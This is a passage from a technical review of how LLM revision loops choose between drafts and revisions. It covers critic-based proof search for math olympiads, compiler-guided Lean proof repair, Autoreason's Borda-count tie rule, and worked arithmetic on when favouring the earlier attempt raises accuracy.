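Choosing among 32 unrevised proofs raised the score about as much as allowing seven revisions did, and combining the two worked best. The model could evidently distinguish its better proofs from its worse ones, at least by the critic's standards. But the critic that graded this test had also supplied the rewards in training, so the two models may miss the same errors. Because each thread submitted its last attempt, the averages also don't show whether revision made any good proofs worse.

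A larger search started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 critiques of each proof. In every round, the system paired each of the 64 highest-scoring proofs with eight critiques, mostly ones that reported faults, and wrote a separate revision for each pair. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results. The search solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90.

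A correct proof can realistically pass all 64 checks only if the critic rarely raises false alarms. If the checks were independent, a false alarm rate of 1.1% per check would block about half of all correct proofs.

### Several critiques in one revision prompt

NVIDIA's system for IMO 2026, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), gives the reviser several critiques at once. Three versions of the company's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra write 384 proofs for each problem, and two of the versions then each check every proof eight times. The system accepts a proof only if it gets full marks in all 16 checks.

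If no proof passes, the system selects up to 16 of the best and puts each one in a revision prompt with up to eight critiques. The three versions write 192 revisions in total, which join the earlier proofs in a shared pool. The process repeats for up to eight rounds. The reviser can check whether other critiques support a complaint, but Moshkov and colleagues did not test how much this helped.

They compared acceptance rules on 300 difficult proofs. A jury of three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) decided which proofs were correct.

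| Full-mark verdicts required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 24 of 24, adding the third version | 1.1% | 82.9% |

Moshkov and colleagues chose the 16-of-16 rule even though it rejected four out of five correct proofs. Accepting a wrong proof ends the search, but a correct proof that the critics reject stays in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it at the end if nothing passes. On a development set of 30 problems, the system accepted proofs for 25, which earned 167 points from the jury. The best rejected proofs for the other five earned 21 of a possible 35 points.

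Discarding proofs early was much riskier. Moshkov and colleagues tried a filter that used less compute, judging each first-round proof three times and keeping only the top 32. When tested on problems that the standard system had solved through revision, the filter discarded the first-round proof that had led to the accepted one in 44% of cases.

Revision also seems to have helped more than extra attempts. With one version of the model, a second round of 128 revisions raised the number of problems with an accepted proof from seven to 12. Doubling the first-round attempts from 128 to 256 raised it only from 13 to 14, though these counts used a looser acceptance rule. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a much smaller model, whose score on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench rose from 40.7 in the first round to 53.4 in the fifth.

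The system scored 30 points at IMO 2026, one more than it needed for a gold medal, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its critics and the jury both estimated about 32 because they gave too much credit to the proofs of those two problems. Even critics from different developers can therefore make the same mistake.

In an even clearer case from the audit of 300 proofs, an accepted proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample disproved its answer. The three versions of Nemotron had given it full marks in all 24 verdicts, though in this case the jury gave it zero.

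### Formal proofs and the better unfinished attempt

A compiler checks every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so a model does not need to judge it. As with program tests, a revision loop can stop at the first version that passes, which keeps revision from breaking a valid proof.

A valid proof can establish the wrong statement if a model has mistranslated the original problem, as *Magenta* (2026) points out. The compiler can also reject a sound mathematical argument because of a mistake in translating it into Lean, or because of outdated notation. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) found that 30 of their test problems used a notation for sums that the installed library could no longer read, so every attempt at those problems failed.

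Revision can still lose partial progress, such as a good outline with one broken step. The method in Liu, Yu and He (2026), *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*, protects this progress with an acceptance rule:

1. A general model and a specialist Lean model each write a proof. If neither compiles, a model acting as judge picks the more promising one as the incumbent.
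2. The system revises the incumbent using the compiler's error messages. If the revision compiles, the search ends.
3. If it doesn't, the judge compares the two failed proofs and their errors. The revision replaces the incumbent only if the judge thinks it is more likely to lead to a valid proof.
4. After a set number of rejections in a row, both models write new proofs and the search starts again from the better one.

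Liu, Yu and He tested how much the starting proof matters by taking ten wrong proofs of one theorem and trying to repair each in five separate runs of up to 32 revisions. Four of the proofs usually became valid within a few revisions, while two rarely did. Chance also mattered, since some runs from the same proof succeeded quickly and others moved further from a solution. Across nine theorems, the number of revisions needed varied more between starting proofs (an average standard deviation of 3.36) than between repeated runs from the same proof (2.41).

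The judge's choices made a modest difference. The full method proved 59.28% of theorems, compared with 57.16% when a random choice replaced the judge, at a slightly lower cost. The judge also picks the starting proofs, so the acceptance rule accounts for only part of the 2.1-point difference. The test also doesn't show what would happen if every revision replaced the old proof, because a random choice sometimes keeps the old one.

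In successful runs, the judge rejected 50.4% of revisions on average. In 39.5% of the successful runs where the valid proof came straight after a comparison, that proof was a revision of the incumbent the judge had kept. Those runs would have continued from a different proof if the newest revision had always won, but some might still have succeeded.

With a limit of 32 model calls per theorem, the method as a whole proved 12.8 percentage points more theorems than its two models averaged in independent attempts, and it used 21.9% fewer calls. Revision produced about 30% of its successful proofs.

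Keeping a failed proof can also hold a model back. Li and Li gave two models four attempts at each of a set of difficult problems and varied what they saw from an earlier failure. These are the numbers of problems solved:

| Material in the prompt | Qwen3.6-27B (167 problems) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (137 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and instruction only | 45 | 34 |
| Compiler error added | 41 | 30 |
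| Failed proof added | 18 | 14 |
| Failed proof and compiler error added | 40 | 12 |

When the models were given only their failed proof, Qwen copied it exactly in 16.6% of attempts and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8%. Adding the compiler error recovered most of the loss for Qwen, mainly by identifying obsolete syntax, but did not help DeepSeek-Prover.

Allowing more attempts did not make repair better than starting afresh. In a separate test, Li and Li gave each model its own set of 11 problems and up to 64 attempts at each. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5% of runs when it could see its earlier proofs and their errors, and in 75.3% when it started afresh each time. Qwen's rates were 44.5% and 62.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

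These experiments had no judge or restarts, and Liu, Yu and He used a different model, GPT-5-mini, for repairs, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. But an acceptance rule can preserve a bad starting proof as easily as a good one. The search by Liu, Yu and He can abandon a bad starting proof because it restarts after repeated rejections.

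## Selection rules that keep the earlier attempt on a tie

In the proof search by Liu, Yu and He, a judge picks the more promising of two attempts. In many other systems, the judge scores each attempt, so two attempts can tie. When Self-Refine was used to generate acronyms, for example, the second and fourth attempts both scored 17 out of 25. A rule that favours earlier attempts on a tie returns the second, because a revision must score higher than the best attempt so far to replace it.

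### How Autoreason picks a winner

SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT (2026), in *Autoreason*, built this rule into a loop for tasks such as writing a business plan, where no test can settle which version is better. Each pass has four steps, and every role goes to a fresh copy of a model that has not seen the earlier discussion:

1. A critic lists problems in the incumbent, A, without suggesting fixes.
2. An author writes a revision, B, that addresses those problems.
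3. A third copy combines the strongest parts of A and B into a synthesis, AB, without knowing which of the two is the incumbent.
4. Three judges rank A, B and AB, which they see in random order under random labels.

A first place earns 3 points, a second place 2 and a third place 1, which is called a Borda count. The version with the most points becomes the incumbent, and the existing incumbent wins any tie. When the incumbent wins two passes in a row, the loop stops and returns it.

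Here is how a tie can arise:

| | A (incumbent) | AB | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Judge 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Judge 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 4 |

A and AB both have 7 points, so A stays.

The rule could affect when the loop stops as well as what it returns. If the judges ranked the versions at random, the incumbent would tie for first place in 11% of passes, and counting those ties as wins would raise its chance of winning a pass from 29% to 40%. Because the loop stops only after the incumbent wins two passes in a row, its average length would fall from about 16 passes to 9. Judges who mostly agree would produce fewer ties, but SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT do not report how many occurred.

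### Results on writing tasks

The main test had five tasks, including a market strategy and a remote-work policy, all written by Claude Sonnet 4. Autoreason ran until it stopped. Four simpler methods each rewrote the same draft 15 times. Seven judges then ranked the final documents, with 35 points as the highest possible score:

| Method | Average points |
|---|---|
| Autoreason | 27.8 |
| Critique, then revise | 22.4 |
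| Harsh criticism and rewriting | 22.0 |
| Minimal improvements | 17.6 |
| "Improve this document" | 12.2 |

Autoreason won three of the five tasks, but it makes about six model calls per pass, while the other methods make one or two. To match the number of calls, SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT also compared it with 90 passes of critique and revision on the market strategy task. Critique and revision scored 11 out of 21 with 90 passes and 16 with 15 passes, while Autoreason scored 15. In the main test, Autoreason had beaten critique and revision on the same task by 35 points to 13, so a single panel's ranking is not very reliable.

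The results also depended on the model. With the newer Sonnet 4.6, Autoreason ran for 50 passes on one open-ended task without stopping, and all seven judges ranked its document last. The judges kept preferring the synthesis, and the incumbent survived only six passes. Autoreason came first on two of three tasks with fixed facts and a word limit.

Using the weaker Haiku 3.5, Autoreason produced documents that all seven judges ranked first on all three tasks. Critique and revision averaged 16.3 points out of 42, compared with 33.7 for the original drafts, and cut one policy from 331 words to 137.

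However, Sonnet 4 judged versions both inside the loop and in the final ranking. Autoreason could therefore select versions that suited its grader, while the other methods had no help from Sonnet 4. When Haiku 3.5 judged inside the loop instead, Autoreason's lead over the original drafts shrank to 2.4 points (20.7 against 18.3, out of 28). That lead came from one task, as Autoreason tied on the second and lost on the third.

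### Results on programming problems

The programming tests used 150 contest problems and allowed six model calls for each. The model saw the results of some public tests while it worked, and hidden tests determined its score. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Model | Autoreason | Critique and revision | No revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 | 40 | 35 | 38 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 61 | 60 |
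| Sonnet 4 | 64 | 58 | 59 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 74 | 73 |

In this version of Autoreason, the model analysed the problem and its own failures, then revised its program up to four times using the test results. It had no judges, synthesis or tie rule, so the scores are evidence about analysing a failure before fixing it and have no bearing on which attempt to keep.

The gains are also small. With Sonnet 4.6, Autoreason solved 11 problems that the unrevised attempts had failed and failed five that they had solved, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With Haiku 4.5, it raised the score on the public tests from 71% to 75% but made no difference on the hidden ones. SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT conclude that this model can already judge its own revisions. But their list of model identifiers gives "claude-3-5-haiku-latest", a name for Haiku 3.5, for these runs, so it is unclear which model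 they tested.

Another comparison also looks wrong. Haiku 3.5 solved 40% of the problems with Autoreason and 31% with best-of-six selection. Best-of-six returned the attempt that passed the most public tests, so its public score should be at least as high as a typical single attempt's. It was 39%, compared with 51% for Haiku without revision, so something other than the selection method must have differed between the runs.

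### Whether the tie rule made a difference

*Autoreason* does not compare its loop with and without the tie rule. SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT partly credit "conservative tiebreaking" for the benefit that remained when weak judges replaced strong ones, but the loop used the rule with both strong and weak judges.

The closest test required a challenger to win by at least two points instead of one, on the task where Sonnet 4.6 had never stopped. With this stricter rule, the loop stopped after 15 passes and its document scored 23 out of 49, compared with 11 for the original loop and 43 for critique and revision. The stronger preference for the incumbent helped a little, though stopping 35 passes sooner may explain the difference by itself.

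In another test, SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT removed the synthesis, which left three judges to rank two versions. This made a tie impossible, and the judges preferred the incumbent in both passes. The earlier version survived this run because it was one of the candidates they could choose, not because of the tie rule.

A third test replaced the Borda count with a vote for first place. The loop stopped at pass 23 with the Borda count but had not stopped by pass 25 with the vote. SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT attribute this to frequent ties. That is puzzling, because a rule that gives the incumbent every tie should make the loop stop sooner. Each method was run only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

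### When keeping the earlier attempt raises accuracy

When answers are either right or wrong and a draft and its revision get the same score, keeping the draft is the better rule exactly when revision made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right among these tied pairs. Keeping the draft preserves the right answers that revision spoiled, but loses the corrections it made. If both answers are right or both are wrong, the choice doesn't affect accuracy.

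In symbols, let t₁ be the share of right-to-wrong pairs that tie and t₂ the share of wrong-to-right pairs that tie. Keeping the earlier attempt is better when

p0 · γ · t₁ > (1 − p0) · c · t₂

If both kinds of pair tie equally often, t₁ and t₂ cancel, leaving the break-even condition for revision. A system should then keep the earlier attempt on ties exactly when revising every answer would lower accuracy. By this rule, it would keep the draft given Zhang's counts for Llama-3.1-70B (159 losses and 122 gains), but choose the revision given the counts for Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems (44 losses and 381 gains).

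A constructed example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that revision corrupts 10% of right answers and corrects 30% of wrong ones. A judge then gives each answer a pass or a fail, passing 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and its verdicts on the two answers are independent. When one answer is right and the other wrong, three things can happen:

- The right answer passes and the wrong one fails: 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%.
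- The wrong answer passes and the right one fails: 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%.
- They tie, with two passes or two fails: 36% + 6% = 42%.

With a baseline accuracy of 90%, revision leaves 81% of all answers right, makes 9% wrong and corrects 3%. If the earlier attempt wins ties, final accuracy is

81% + 9% × (0.54 + 0.42) + 3% × 0.54 = 91.3%

If the later attempt wins ties, it is

81% + 9% × 0.54 + 3% × (0.54 + 0.42) = 88.7%

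The same arithmetic gives the results of other rules, and of the same rules with a baseline of 40%:

| Rule | Baseline 90% | Baseline 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep the draft | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Always return the revision | 84.0% | 54.0% |
| Return the revision only if the draft fails | 90.9% | 50.4% |
| Higher score wins, earlier attempt on ties | 91.3% | 49.6% |
| Higher score wins, later attempt on ties | 88.7% | 55.4% |
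| Always pick the right answer if there is one | 93.0% | 58.0% |

For these rates, favouring the earlier attempt on a tie is better than favouring the later one when the baseline is above 75%, and worse when it is below. At a baseline of 90%, breaking ties by a coin toss would give exactly 90.0%, eliminating the gain from using the judge.

### Revising only the drafts that a critic rejects

These figures are for a system that revises every draft. Many systems revise only the drafts that a critic has found fault with, and those drafts are less likely to be correct.

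Suppose that the judge in the example first acts as a critic. Of 1,000 drafts, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The judge criticises 90 of the right drafts and 60 of the wrong ones, so only 60% of the 150 criticised drafts are right. That is below the break-even baseline of 75%, even though 90% of all the drafts are right. At the same rates as before, revising those 150 drafts would turn nine right answers wrong and fix 18 wrong ones.

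Which attempt should now win a tie depends on where the draft's score comes from. If the judge scores both the draft and the revision, corrected and spoiled answers tie at the same rate, and favouring the revision gives slightly better accuracy (91.3% compared with 90.9%). If the system reuses the critic's verdict, every draft has already failed, so a tie means that the revision has failed too. On average, only 1.8 of the 18 corrected answers would fail, compared with 5.4 of the nine spoiled ones, so favouring the draft is better by the same margin (91.3% compared with 90.9%).

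The earlier-on-ties rule also achieves 91.3% accuracy when the system revises all 1,000 drafts. With a pass-or-fail judge, a revision can beat a draft only if the draft failed, so revising the 850 drafts that passed would not change which answers are selected. Reusing the critic's verdict to revise only the 150 drafts that failed gives the same accuracy.

The relevant corruption rate is also different here, because it covers only correct answers that received a false alarm, and it can be much higher than the overall rate. In Tanveer's pilot, the pipeline corrupted 6% of all correct solutions but 17% of those that received a false alarm. In Farrag's test of code reviewers, the two figures were about 3% and 17%.

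In the example with fresh scores, revision would spoil more answers than the 18 it corrects if it spoiled more than 20% of the drafts with false alarms. So a designer who knows only a model's overall baseline and corruption rate can't tell which attempt should win ties.

### Early errors and repeated rounds

Keeping the earlier attempt on a tie protects wrong answers as well as right ones. With a baseline of 40%, revision in the example fixes 18% of all answers. The judge scores both versions the same in 42% of those cases, so the rule discards a correction on 7.6% of all questions.

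Further rounds can reverse this disadvantage. In each round, the earlier-on-ties rule replaces 16.2% of wrong answers with right ones, because a correction has to beat the incumbent outright, and loses only 0.4% of right answers. The later-on-ties rule fixes 28.8% and loses 4.6%. Putting these rates into the formula for many rounds gives:

| Rounds | Earlier attempt on ties | Later attempt on ties |
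|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 49.6% | 55.4% |
| 3 | 64.2% | 72.6% |
| 5 | 74.4% | 80.2% |
| 9 | 86.3% | 85.0% |
| Limit | 97.6% | 86.2% |

The rule that favours earlier attempts does worse for the first eight rounds and better in every round after that. Using the one-round condition to choose a rule for a long loop can therefore lead to the wrong choice.

But the projection assumes that the judge's verdicts are independent in every round. If the judge instead always gave the same answer the same verdict, a wrong draft that passed would never be replaced, because no revision can score higher than a pass. In the example, this would happen on 24% of the questions, which would limit accuracy to 76% however long the loop ran. Real loops will fall somewhere between these two extremes, because repeated checks by one model tend to repeat the same mistakes.

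Autoreason's loop usually stops well before such long-run effects would appear. In an analysis of 17 runs, stopping after two successive wins took 3.9 passes on average. Stopping after a single win would have been too early in 94% of runs, meaning that a challenger would later have displaced the incumbent, though the later versions weren't necessarily better. On the market strategy, SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT ran the loop for ten more passes after it would have stopped, and six of seven judges preferred the earlier document.

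A search can also keep its best attempt without always revising that attempt. Tang, Hu and colleagues, in *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, devised a method that gradually loses interest in a program after failed repairs. If a program passes a share h of its tests and N attempts to repair it have failed, the estimated chance that the next repair will succeed is

(1 + C·h) / (2 + C + N)

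where C sets how much weight the test results get. With C at 10, a program that passes 80% of its tests starts at 75%, and one that passes 60% starts at 58%. After four failed repairs, the first program's estimate drops below the second's. The method also adds some randomness, so weaker programs occasionally get a turn before that.

Tang and colleagues compared this with several simpler strategies, one of which always repaired the program that passed the most tests. Their method needed about half as many model calls on the hardest contest problems, and between a fifth and a half as many on a software verification task. It had no advantage on introductory problems. Each of these tasks has a reliable check for a finished solution, so the search could stop at the first program that passed, without risking replacing it with a wrong one.

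### Returning the last attempt, or the first accepted one

Some systems never compare attempts. In an appendix, *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) reports a test in which a maths model solved a problem and then judged its solution. If it judged the solution wrong, it tried again, up to a limit of eight attempts. The system returned the first solution that the model accepted, or the eighth if it accepted none.

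At the same temperature, this procedure scored lower than a single answer in five of six comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.3 points. In one case, the model had to count the ways to pair one of four bowls with one of four glasses, and it correctly answered 4 × 4 = 16. In its critique, the model accepted the calculation but rejected the solution for assuming that each bowl must go with a glass of the same colour, although the solution had not assumed this.

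The loss likely came from the model rejecting good solutions and accepting bad ones, both of which Wang and colleagues observed. Returning the eighth attempt probably didn't cause it. Each attempt started from the question alone, so if the model rejected all eight, the last was no more likely to be right than the first. The order of attempts helps predict which is right only when later ones build on earlier ones.

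*LeanSearch v2* (2026) describes a similar fallback in a system that finds useful theorems for a proof. A model revises its proof sketch up to three times, and if a judge accepts none of the versions, the system uses the latest. These revisions build on one another, so choosing the latest could matter.

In *Critic-CoT*, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-70B to check solutions step by step and to revise from the first faulty step. The revision loop returned the first solution that its critic accepted. After eight failed revisions in a row, it restarted from the original solution, which kept it from building on a long chain of bad changes.

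Revision raised accuracy from 91.7% to 93.3% on grade-school maths problems and from 57.6% to 57.8% on 500 harder problems, where the gain amounts to one problem. Zheng and colleagues gained more on the harder set by using the critic to discard solutions before voting, which raised the score of a 512-solution vote from 65.4% to 68.4%. They did not test the restart separately.

### Requiring a higher score

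A rule that accepts a revision only if it scores strictly higher keeps the earlier attempt on a tie. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) used this rule to prepare training data in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*. A judge scored solutions from 0 to 1, a model revised those that scored below 0.4, and the system kept a revision only if it scored higher than the original. Some low-scoring solutions could not be fixed, and the rule was meant to discard revisions that failed to improve them.

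Mohsin and colleagues report that 87.8% of these repairs succeeded within three rounds. They measured success by the judge's own score, so the figure doesn't show how many solutions became correct. In general, the scores correlated well with correctness (0.85).

Other systems compare the original and refined answers directly. *The ART of LLM Refinement* uses questions to decide whether an answer needs refinement, then ranks the refined answer against the original. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a judge compares each refinement with the answer before it. Without the judge, the ninth answer beat the sixth only 40% of the time, so the three extra rounds made the answers worse on balance.

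Some systems break ties in a fixed order for reasons unrelated to revision. In *AutoRL* (2026), three agents rank proposals for improving a training run, and the system breaks ties by the proposals' identifiers. In *ODSA* (2026), one of the comparison methods has a judge choose among independent answers, and it uses the first answer if the judge doesn't choose one. Independent answers from the same model are equally likely to be right, so taking the first is only a convenient default. Choosing the first of several revisions, however, assumes that revision does more harm than good.

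### Keeping the previous answer by default

Zhang's cautious prompt for maths problems told the model to reply KEEP unless it found a definite contradiction, in which case it could reply CHANGE and give a new answer. If the reply was unclear, the system usually kept the old answer.

Under this rule, OLMo-3-7B, an open model, got the same 533 of 1,319 problems right before and after revision. The model explicitly kept 869 answers, and the system kept another 432 by default. The second call to the model corrected none of the 786 wrong answers.

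The rule did more for other models. These are accuracies on the same set of problems:

| Model | Draft | After KEEP or CHANGE | New answer always taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 43.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.9% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 47.5% | 48.6% | 26.8% |

Without the default to the earlier attempt, Qwen2.5-32B would have scored zero. That score cannot reflect its mathematical ability, and Zhang warns that these differences come partly from replies in the wrong format. Protection against garbled replies is still useful, because a system that always takes the newest output will accept them too. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose drafts were mostly wrong, the default lowered the score by 1.8 points, as expected from the tie condition.

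### Refining only the hard problems

*MAGICORE* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) revises solutions only for problems it classes as hard, then applies a rule for accepting the revisions. The model writes 40 solutions to each maths problem, and two reward models, separate models trained to judge solutions, score them. A problem counts as hard only if the most common answer scores poorly and no answer clearly stands out. For an easy problem, the system chooses the answer by a vote weighted by the scores.

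For a hard problem, the model revises all 40 solutions, using the reward model's scores for individual steps to locate errors. The best 40 of the 80 old and new solutions then go on to the weighted vote or another round. A good early solution can therefore survive any number of bad revisions if it scores well.

These are the results for Llama-3-8B after one round:

| Method | MMLU (maths questions) | MATH |
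|---|---|---|
| Weighted vote, no revision | 64.7% | 44.0% |
| Revise every problem | 60.9% | 38.8% |
| Revise if the top answer scores poorly | 66.4% | 43.6% |
| Revise if no answer stands out | 66.1% | 44.2% |
| Revise only if both are true | 67.3% | 46.0% |

Revising everything lowered scores by 3.8 and 5.2 points, while revising only the hard problems raised them by 2.6 and 2.0. The looser gates, which send more problems to revision, lost most of the gain on MATH. When Chen and colleagues instead asked Llama-3-8B itself whether a problem needed revision, scores were 1.0 to 2.6 points lower than with the reward models. The MATH test had 500 problems, so a two-point gain is ten problems, but the drop from revising everything is too large to be chance.

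Reward models give scores with many decimal places, so exact ties between different solutions are rare and a tie rule would almost never apply. The pass-or-fail judge in the constructed example, however, gave tied scores on 42% of the pairs that mattered. Coarse scores make the tie rule more important, but they do not make favouring the earlier attempt any more correct. A designer with a coarse judge might do better to get finer scores than to improve the tie rule. Finer scores help only if they track correctness, because otherwise a meaningless difference in the third decimal place could let a worse revision win.

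### When the judge shares the author's mistakes

A tie rule applies only to ties, so it can't help when the judge mistakenly prefers the revision. A judge would make this mistake if it repeated the critic's error in the yogurt problem.

The rule is more useful when the judge can't detect what is wrong with a revision. Suppose that in the example, with a baseline of 90%, the judge passes 90% of newly corrupted answers instead of 40%, perhaps because they come from a model that reasons like the judge. Ties then make up 82% of the right-to-wrong pairs. Final accuracy is 90.8% if ties go to the earlier attempt and 84.7% if they go to the later one, a gap of 6.1 points, up from 2.5.

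According to the abstract of *Autoreason*, its judges share none of the biases behind the revisions because each starts without the document's history. But a new conversation does not change the model, and SHL0MS and HERMES AGENT acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that judges from the same model share systematic biases.

On the task where Sonnet 4.6 kept choosing the synthesis, they tried to correct for such a bias by adding a verifier to check whether each judge was merely rewarding length or detail. The attempt failed. The verifier kept confirming the judges' choices, and the incumbent won only one of 15 passes.
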